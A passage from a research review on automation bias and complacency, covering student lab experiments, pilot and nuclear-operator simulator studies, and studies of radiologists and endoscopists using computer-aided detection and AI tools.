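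Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and experts in three. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that experience changed the trade-off, although three experiments would probably reveal only a large difference. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have tested nuclear control-room operators, accept that the criteria for choosing the 18 studies were reasonable. But they object that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict performance in a control room.

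### Which remedies worked

One possible remedy is to let people practise with planted faults. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. All the students had already practised finding and managing faults by hand in a four-hour session.

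The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

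At the first missed fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned failed to act in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed faults. The effect is very large, but the groups were small (the percentages fit 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11). At the second missed fault, 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the trained group failed to act in time, so the warned group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from training.

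The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 per cent of them carried out the wrong repair, with about the same result in both groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. They had learned to distrust the aid's diagnoses but still trusted it to alert them to faults. A training course would therefore have to include every kind of failure it was meant to guard against, which its designers would have to identify in advance.

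Students who checked more tended to make fewer mistakes. Those who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had first looked at every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. These students weren't complacent on that occasion, and requiring them to look at the readings would not have helped.

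Instructions have been less effective. In a second experiment, Skitka gave three kinds of instruction to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions, and another that they had to. A third group was told to verify and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong directions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, making about a third fewer commission errors than the first.

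None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" on the screen with every direction also made no difference to either kind of error. The claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias is therefore correct if "prevent" means eliminate. But a one-third reduction still justifies giving a short explanation.

Adding a second person had no significant effect either, in a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Given how much the scores varied, the experiment would probably have detected a reduction of one error in six opportunities, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring and also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a second person who checks independently and has no other work.

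Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested another remedy, making people accountable for their performance, on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect. But when they looked at the data afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This may be because careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable, in which case employers might achieve nothing by encouraging the feeling in others.

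The remaining remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman and others called this adaptive automation, in which people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, which include overreliance and difficulty in returning to manual control. A period of manual work could help with both, because it gives the operator practice and a fresh look at the readings. The benefit may not last long enough to be useful if people quickly fall back into old habits. In the 1993 experiment, the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes of automation.

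### From students to trained pilots

The main advantage of these experiments is that they can establish causes. Skitka's two groups faced the same events on the same screen, so the aid must have caused the difference in omissions. Accident investigators usually can't compare a crew with one that flew the same flight without an autopilot.

The failure rates are unrealistic. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than an airline would accept from an autopilot. But the high rate makes it harder to excuse participants for missing the failures. By the earlier inequality, *pL* > *c*, a failure rate of 12 in 100 makes checking worthwhile if the loss from missing a failure (*L*) is more than about eight times the effort of a check (*c*). In real work, a glance at a gauge nearly always meets that condition. Moray and Inagaki's objection that a sensible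 person rarely checks a reliable machine has little force when the aid fails this often.

However, the students had very little to lose. They received course credit for taking part, and no one would be hurt if they let a gauge stay in the red, so they may have been checking as often as was sensible for them. Boredom could also matter. In the Prinzel study that Gawron describes, scores for complacency and proneness to boredom had a correlation of 0.596. An experiment in which bored volunteers watch gauges may exaggerate how inattentive people are when their own safety depends on the result.

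For these reasons, the 41 per cent miss rate is not a reliable estimate for any workplace. Professionals have more reason to check, which should lower the rate, while rarer failures should raise it if Bailey and Scerbo are right. Laboratory experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

Laboratory sessions show that complacency can develop within half an hour. They are too short to capture what happens over several years, as operators lose manual skill but also learn a machine's quirks, hear about its failures from colleagues and sometimes suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

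The tasks also gave skilled people little chance to show their skill. An experienced engineer may notice that a reading is implausible even though it is within limits. But anyone can see that a needle is in a red zone, so Skitka's task would not reveal that advantage. Comparing students with experts on such a task could make expertise look less useful than it is.

Galster and Parasuraman came closer to studying real operators in 2001, when they tested countermeasures to complacency in general aviation pilots with instrument ratings. These pilots are trained to read their instruments and qualified to fly by them when they can't see outside. The work was part of a larger NASA project that found automation-related losses of performance in pilots too. In the project's studies, instrument-rated pilots flew a simulated light aircraft while researchers recorded their performance, heart rate and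 eye movements. Adjusting the automation to the pilot's workload produced systematic benefits compared with leaving it fixed. The pilots had the relevant skill, but they flew a research simulator, and general aviation pilots don't usually spend thousands of hours supervising an airliner's automation.

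## Simulator studies of airline pilots and nuclear control-room operators

A full-size simulator reproduces a cockpit or control room closely enough for researchers to test how working pilots and operators respond to planted faults. These studies are expensive, so they usually have few participants. The participants also know that something will probably go wrong, so they presumably watch more closely than they would on a routine flight or shift. If they miss a fault anyway, they would probably miss it at work too, but catching it is weaker evidence that they would catch it at work.

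### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots chances to make omission and commission errors by planting events in simulated flights. The experiment also tested accountability.

One event was a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire, but "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, all of them did.

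Shutting it down may still have been a reasonable choice. Let *q* be the probability that the fire is real, *F* the loss from leaving a burning engine running, and *S* the loss from shutting down a healthy one. Shutting down is better when

*qF* > (1 − *q*)*S*.

If ignoring a fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the pilot should act whenever *q* is above about 1 in 100. A message from a fairly reliable warning system easily raises *q* above that threshold. But the other indicators would have lowered *q*, perhaps by a lot, and checking them takes only seconds. The pilots' mistake was to skip this check or to give its result too little weight.

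Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report on the cockpits that a modernised American air traffic system would require, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) call this "phantom memory" and describe it as a tendency to see what one expects to see. An investigator who asks an experienced pilot whether he confirmed a warning may therefore get a sincere and detailed answer that is wrong.

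In the 1998 study, pilots with more experience tended to show more automation bias, though the 2012 report doesn't give the size of the correlation. Experience itself may not be the cause, since the more experienced pilots may have been older or have trained on different aircraft. All the participants were professionals, so the correlation can't show how they would have compared with beginners. But it does suggest that a pilot with 15,000 hours is not necessarily a safer monitor than one with 5,000.

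### Whether a second pilot helps

Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch what the other misses. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested this in 2001 with professional pilots and, in a parallel study, with students. Automation bias persisted in two-person crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing, which agrees with Skitka's result for pairs of students. The phantom memories of the engine fire also persisted, even though both crew members had watched the same screens.

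Some arithmetic shows how surprising it is if a crew does no better than one pilot. Let *m* be the chance that each pilot misses a fault, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two pilots always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

Suppose a pilot working alone misses 40 per cent of faults. This figure is invented, but the pattern would be similar for others.

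| How the two pilots watch | Each pilot misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and as carefully as when alone | 40% | 16% |
| As carefully as when alone, with partly linked misses (*r* = 0.5) | 40% | 28% |
| As carefully as when alone, but missing the same faults (*r* = 1) | 40% | 40% |
| Independently, but each less carefully because of the other | 63% | 40% |

The last two rows give the same crew performance for different reasons. If both pilots rely on the same misleading message, the second pilot needs a separate source of information, such as an instrument that doesn't feed the warning system. If each relaxes because the other is there, an airline might do better to make each pilot solely responsible for particular checks. Comparing crews with pilots who work alone can't show which explanation is right.

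A second pilot is still useful for running checklists, talking to air traffic control and taking over if the other pilot falls ill. But an airline shouldn't calculate a crew's miss rate by multiplying the two pilots' individual miss rates.

In the 2001 study, the best predictors of how well pilots did were their performance on a control leg and the importance of the event. The control-leg result suggests stable differences between pilots, which would make it worth testing individuals as well as changing the rules for crews.

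### How autopilots change modes on their own

An autopilot mode determines what the autopilot holds steady and which controls it uses. Suppose a pilot sets a target of 10,000 feet and starts a climb. In the first mode, the engines stay at climb power while the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. Near the target, without further instruction from the pilot, the autopilot switches to a capture mode that gradually levels the aircraft, and then to a third mode that holds the altitude.

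Other modes engage only when a condition is met. A pilot can arm an approach mode miles from the airport, and it will take over when the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway. Modes can also disengage. On some aircraft, changing the target altitude during the capture cancels it, and the aircraft keeps climbing at the rate it had at that moment, even though the pilot probably only meant to correct a number.

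The main sign of these changes is usually a few letters on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display. A pilot who is looking elsewhere can easily miss it. In a common example from a survey of pilots at a US airline, reported in AeroSafety World (2010), air traffic control assigns a different runway late in the flight, the pilots reprogram the flight computer, and they don't notice that the descent mode has changed. The survey's term for this is "distraction complacency", although a pilot could miss the change simply because he was busy typing.

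Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots' awareness of modes during the 1990s. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Applications*, their final report to NASA on this work, Woods and Sarter (1998) credit computerised cockpits with benefits for both economy and safety. In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues cite Sarter and Woods's 1994 work as evidence that pilots fail to notice changes that matter to their task. They also cite the pair's 1995 work on misunderstandings that arise when a flight computer does not work the way the pilot thinks it does.

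Pilots may fail to monitor automation because they scan their instruments badly or because they don't know what the system should be doing, and these two problems need different remedies. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tried to separate them by tracking the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. Mumaw (2000) asks which problem is responsible in slides that evidently describe the same experiment. Captains and first officers flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles with real airline checklists, while someone in another room played air traffic control. The researchers built several events into the flight to test monitoring.

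Poor knowledge was the more important cause, at least when pilots failed to recognise that a displayed mode was inappropriate. According to Mosier and colleagues' summary, pilots frequently looked at the mode display during the problem but didn't know enough about the system to see that anything was wrong. A researcher who measured complacency by counting glances would have called these pilots vigilant. Poor knowledge can't explain every missed mode change, since a pilot who is reprogramming the computer may not look at the display at all.

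In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman cite this result as a limit on eye tracking, and add that people may also know about something they haven't looked at directly. For example, a pilot could learn of a mode change from a colleague's remark. These limits matter because, according to Mumaw, accidents have pushed trainers towards eye tracking as a primary tool for judging how well pilots monitor.

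People can look at a scene and still fail to notice changes in it, which researchers call change blindness. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment in which people studied photographs for a memory test and failed to notice when the men in them swapped hats. To notice a change, people must have registered the details beforehand, and they are very poor at predicting whether they will notice. A log of recent changes can help. One that listed changes in a sortable table worked much better than letting operators replay events at high speed.

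Better teaching may help too. According to the 2012 report, training mostly gives pilots recipes for using the automation instead of explaining how it works. In a 2003 study, Casner gave students at a professional pilot academy 18 hours of classes on the concepts behind cockpit automation. Their average scores in a written exam and a simulator check were between 82 and 91 per cent. The study shows that students can learn the material in a few days, but it doesn't show whether they would notice an unexpected mode change years later.

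### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* whether airline pilots can still fly without the automation they supervise. They distinguished the hand-eye skills of reading instruments and moving the controls from the cognitive skills of tracking the aircraft's position, planning the next step and diagnosing faults. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found in 1971 that well-learned hand-eye skills persisted after four months without flying, while cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

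The 16 participants were active 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) at Memphis, where most of them had never been. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request, but the researchers had told him not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

All 16 pilots had practised flying on basic instruments early in their training. Only two still practised, even occasionally, without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Yet they flew reasonably well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses and missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot, they missed one of 48 altitudes, which was not a significant difference. Speed control was worse during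 the busy missed approach, where pilots broke the limit on 12 of 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

The pilots had more trouble when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. They then had to navigate with radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but none still practised.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made an error |
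|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Respecting the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

The first two rows show that the pilots still knew how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to keep consulting the chart and work out what came next. Four of them didn't descend to an altitude they had read on the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed all three phases without any of these errors.

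The Flight Safety Foundation mentions earlier studies with a similar result, in which researchers questioned pilots during automated flight and some could not say where they were.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made an altimeter lag, skewed a heading indicator and blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot said something was wrong, a far better rate than Skitka's students achieved when their aid was silent. But 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude because they followed the faulty altimeter.

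All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed, though some of them may have checked too late. Trusting automation too much can't explain these errors, because the pilots followed a faulty instrument instead of the flight director's guidance.

The airspeed failure caused the most trouble. Fifteen pilots slowed the aircraft until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of them got at least four of these warnings before they resolved the problem, and one got 13. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added power. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument failures did no better than the rest, perhaps because they only rehearse a few familiar failures.

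These results refine Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they need to take over. Pilots' manual control had held up better than her argument implies, but their ability to track and diagnose a situation had declined. This casts doubt on the idea that steering by hand for ten minutes a week will keep pilots competent, because steering while following the flight director leaves out most of the work they did badly.

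The researchers suspected that the cause was how pilots used the time that automation saved them. Like Casner and Schooler, they asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot and 6.9 per cent of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers found no such link with errors in hand-flying.

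If this explanation is right, a pilot who fails to follow what the automation does may miss the current fault and also become worse at handling the next one. But a correlation of 0.56 among 16 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also didn't test the same pilots before their years with automation, so pilots who had always found navigation difficult may also have been more inclined to let their minds wander when a computer did it for them.

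### The dispute over nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find that more automation left expert operators worse prepared when something failed, although skill loss and poor awareness are two reasons to expect that it would. They studied the operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant.

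Jamieson and Skraaning had long doubted the standard view of levels of automation. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", lists a series of automation studies going back to 1997 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme. In the article *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they asked why design advice still relied on a model whose predictions they considered doubtful.

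The operators in the 2020 study used a computerised procedure system to test the part of the plant that relieves excess pressure. They worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation. The researchers planted a fault in which a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation handled it no worse, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect, the finding that more automation helps when it works and hurts when it fails, had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

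Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four were defending their own meta-analysis, but their main objection is hard to answer. The valve broke, but the procedure system that helped the operators kept working. A proper test would have had the procedure system stop, suggest a wrong step or fail to mention a critical state. While that system still works, more help from it may well make operators better at handling a broken valve.

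This makes the experiment a poor test of complacency towards a faulty aid. It still provides some evidence about whether operators lose track of a plant when a computer carries out their procedures. If they had lost track badly, they should have been slower to notice or deal with the valve.

Whether the operators had lost track of the plant's state depends on how one measures situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could do well on this test while barely looking at the screens.

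With more automation, however, the operators reported more of the problems that people have when they are out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance hadn't changed. Their critics reply that the rating questions addressed the issue more directly than any other part of the study, and ask why the researchers collected the answers if they meant to discount them.

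The study may also have been too small to detect a harmful effect. It had eight crews in each condition, and crews worked under more than one condition. If a comparison used the same eight crews in both conditions, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the average change was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. That is a large effect, and a smaller harmful effect might still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

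Wickens and colleagues also complain that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. This omission seems less serious for a plant manager who only wants to know whether operators can cope with a fault.

Both sides accept that there is too little evidence from real operators, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning could also cite a 2009 study of people planning routes for drones, whose results conflicted with the lumberjack effect, though the meta-analysis had already included that study.

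The debate has since moved to what counts as an automation failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of such failures after examining several airline accidents. One commentator welcomed it as a guide to future research but found that some of its definitions overlapped. The commentator also recommended analysing the earlier results with Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour no effect. Skraaning and Jamieson then replied to their critics. This exchange did not provide the missing experiment, in which expert crews use an aid that sometimes gives them a wrong step.

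### Where expertise protects and where it doesn't

Few of these studies compared experts with novices on the same task, so they can't measure how much protection expertise gives. They can show that the protection is incomplete and suggest where it is weakest. Riley did compare pilots with students, and the pilots relied more on the aid. In a 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues call this greater reliance inappropriate because it continued after the aid had failed.

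The same report gives a plausible reason why skill helps with some faults more than others. Expert pilots are good at recognising patterns in uncertain cues. An experienced pilot can see from the view out of the window when to start descending, while a novice may need a calculation. But much of a supervisor's work is checking whether numbers and settings on a screen are consistent with one another. A misplaced decimal point doesn't look dangerous, so even an experienced pilot has to read the number and think about it. When experts have to reason through an unfamiliar fault, they make mistakes similar to those of novices.

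The pilots in Casner's study fit this account fairly well. They could steer, and they noticed almost every instrument fault, but many had trouble working out what the conflicting readings meant. The engine fire fits less well, because those pilots knew which other indicators to consult but acted on the message anyway.

Experience with one machine can also mislead pilots about its replacement, because they may not look for differences in what a display means if they think they recognise it. The 2012 report describes a simulator study of approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, in which pilots used either a display of the other aircraft's position or one that predicted it. The prediction display was associated with a slightly lower workload when speed control was familiar, though the difference was not quite significant, and a higher workload when speed control was new and automatic.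 The researchers thought that the prediction display's resemblance to one the pilots already knew had helped them only while the rest of the system was familiar too.

Mosier and colleagues cite research showing that experts are better than novices at planning ahead, managing their attention and knowing what they don't know. These skills could help experts decide when to check, but the pilots who remembered nonexistent evidence of a fire are a reason for caution about leaving that decision to them. To judge whether they have checked enough, people especially need to know what they have seen, and these pilots were wrong about that.

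## Studies of doctors reading with computer assistance

Experts are easier to compare with beginners in medicine than in aviation. Researchers can show the same scan to a doctor with five months of experience and one with ten years, and a biopsy or later screening establishes whether the patient had cancer. A doctor can also read the same scan twice, once with a computer's help and once without.

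Most of these studies use mammograms, which are breast-screening X-rays. The reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the percentage of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the percentage of healthy women whom the reader doesn't recall.

### Computer prompts before modern AI

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was used in breast screening long before today's AI. The software marks areas that might be abnormal with "prompts", and the reader judges what they are. In a British trial of one product, the R2 ImageChecker, 50 professionals read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, both with and without prompts. The prompts did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity.

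The software failed to mark the cancer in only about 16 of those cases, too few to show how readers respond when it fails. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had left some of these mammograms blank and marked only the wrong places on others. Twenty readers from the earlier trial reviewed the set with the software's prompts and caught 52 per cent of the cancers on average.

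That figure is low, but the cancers might have been hard to see. To check, the researchers gave the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who caught significantly more cancers. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark.

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided to recruit the second group only after seeing the first group's results. However, the first group, which had the prompts, included 12 radiologists and the second included six, so a difference in qualifications probably doesn't explain why the first group did worse.

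The change in the software's reliability matters more. It had missed about three in ten cancers when these readers last used it, and in this experiment it missed two in three. The researchers tried to hide the drop because readers who noticed it might have used the prompts differently. The readers' trust may have been about right for the software they knew, so the experiment shows what can happen when a machine becomes much less reliable and nobody tells its users.

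Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, went back to the original trial to see whether its flat average concealed opposite effects. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's ability, also without prompts, as

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

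with both percentages written as fractions. This is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They then estimated how prompts changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

Computer prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less able readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, so a typical reader in this group found less than one extra cancer. The prompts lowered the sensitivity of the six most able readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, so a typical reader in that group missed about two more. Across all the readings in these two groups, there were about 32 extra detections and 13 extra misses, so a trial that reported only the average would show a small benefit or none.

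Earlier analyses by the same researchers indicated that the software tended to fail on cancers that people also found difficult, which may explain why the best readers lost the most. When the software does not flag such a cancer, a strong reader may overlook something they might have found alone, whereas a weak reader would probably have missed it anyway.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The analysis was exploratory, the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the loss for the top six could be anywhere from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Readers who come top in one condition have also usually had some luck, so they will tend to do worse in the other condition whether or not it includes a computer. Luck has the opposite effect for the cancers, because those that readers missed most often without prompts should look easier the second time. The original trial also looked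 for a difference between able and less able readers and found none.

Other studies of CAD were more favourable. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study with 19 radiologists, prompts raised sensitivity from 32.2 to 42.1 per cent on a set of cancers that screening had originally missed. But the radiologists also recalled more of the women without cancer, up from 16.9 to 23.9 per cent. Their score on the ability measure above rose from 0.153 to 0.182. So they found most of the extra cancers because they recalled more women overall, and only a few because they got better at telling which women had cancer.

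### Radiologists given wrong ratings

A prompt only tells a reader where to look, but newer systems also suggest a conclusion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how radiologists respond when that conclusion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide on the next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had actually chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

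| Radiologists | Average experience of mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy was about 60 points lower with wrong suggestions for the least experienced group and 37 points lower for the most experienced, a drop a little over a third smaller. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, especially the less experienced, but was surprised that they also affected the highly experienced.

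The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. A clear difference appeared only when it was wrong, which is when a hospital most needs veterans. A hospital that assessed its radiologists while a good AI system was helping them could therefore conclude that beginners were as safe as veterans.

Even the very experienced doctors gained little from their own judgement in this test. In the main set, 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, so copying every one would have given an accuracy of 70 per cent. This group's scores imply an overall accuracy of about 71 per cent. They corrected nearly half the wrong suggestions but also rejected almost a fifth of the right ones.

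The beginners had some reason to defer to the system. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that they rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. If a beginner really is that much worse than the system, following it is sensible, even though doing so led to the 19.8 per cent result. This justification is harder to make for someone with 11 years of experience.

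These percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real clinics. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for diagnosis, points out that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Dratsch and colleagues also didn't have the radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions, so if the 12 cases with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, that difficulty caused some of the drop.

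The veterans were experts in mammography but had never used this system before, and ten correct answers were enough for them to give it considerable weight. The experiment can't show what a radiologist would do after five years with the same product.

Experience seems to protect better against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with nine readers, who checked scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent. Dratsch and colleagues also found beginners most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. An expert can look at a marked loop of artery and recognise that it is harmless.

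When an AI tool fails to mark a cancer, it gives the expert no prompt to look more closely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. On 14 healthy cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, so the false marks did no apparent harm.

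Complacency may not account for the whole fall in sensitivity. The specificity figures mean that readers recalled 79 per cent of those healthy women when working alone and 61 per cent with the tool. They may therefore have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. But the recall rate fell by 18 points for the healthy women and 32 points for the unmarked cancers, so a general reluctance of that size would leave a good part of the larger drop unexplained.

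Chen's team also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4 per cent shorter. These changes fit the idea that people search less carefully when the tool marks nothing, but they seem too small to explain so many missed cancers. Perhaps the readers saw something suspicious and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it. In that case, making them look for longer wouldn't help much.

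### Detection after doctors get used to AI

A doctor who relies on AI for months might also become worse at working without it, an effect medical researchers call deskilling. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that highlights possible growths on the live video raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

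Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare examinations done without the software in the three months before AI came into routine use and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 examinations. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

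The study was observational, so other causes remain possible. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or a change in how the clinics ran may have had an effect. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, and the association persisted, but they couldn't adjust for anything missing from the records. Comparing these clinics with similar ones that didn't adopt AI during the same months would have helped, since a fall there too would have pointed to a different cause.

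Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

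| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from where it had been at the start. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

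The two studies can both be right. As Pedersen and colleagues explain, the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during a period when they were also using AI on other patients. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI entirely. A doctor who switches back and forth may keep waiting for the software to highlight something even when it is off. That would be a habit of attention rather than a lost skill, and it could disappear within weeks of removing the software.

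The Norwegian study also can't rule out a loss only somewhat smaller than the Polish one. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, or roughly 5 points, compared with 6 in Poland. The study counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it left out the smallest growths, which are easy to overlook and account for much of the software's benefit in trials. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps after using AI and three found more, a difference that the average doesn't show.

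Trainees are a separate problem because they have no earlier skill to fall back on, though a highlighted polyp also shows them what a polyp looks like. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that learning with the software improved trainees' later performance. They studied only six doctors and used existing records, so this is weak evidence too, but it goes against the assumption that people who learn with a machine must learn less.

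### Wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can check a computer's mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot. Sánchez observes that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a busy physician has more reason to skip the check.

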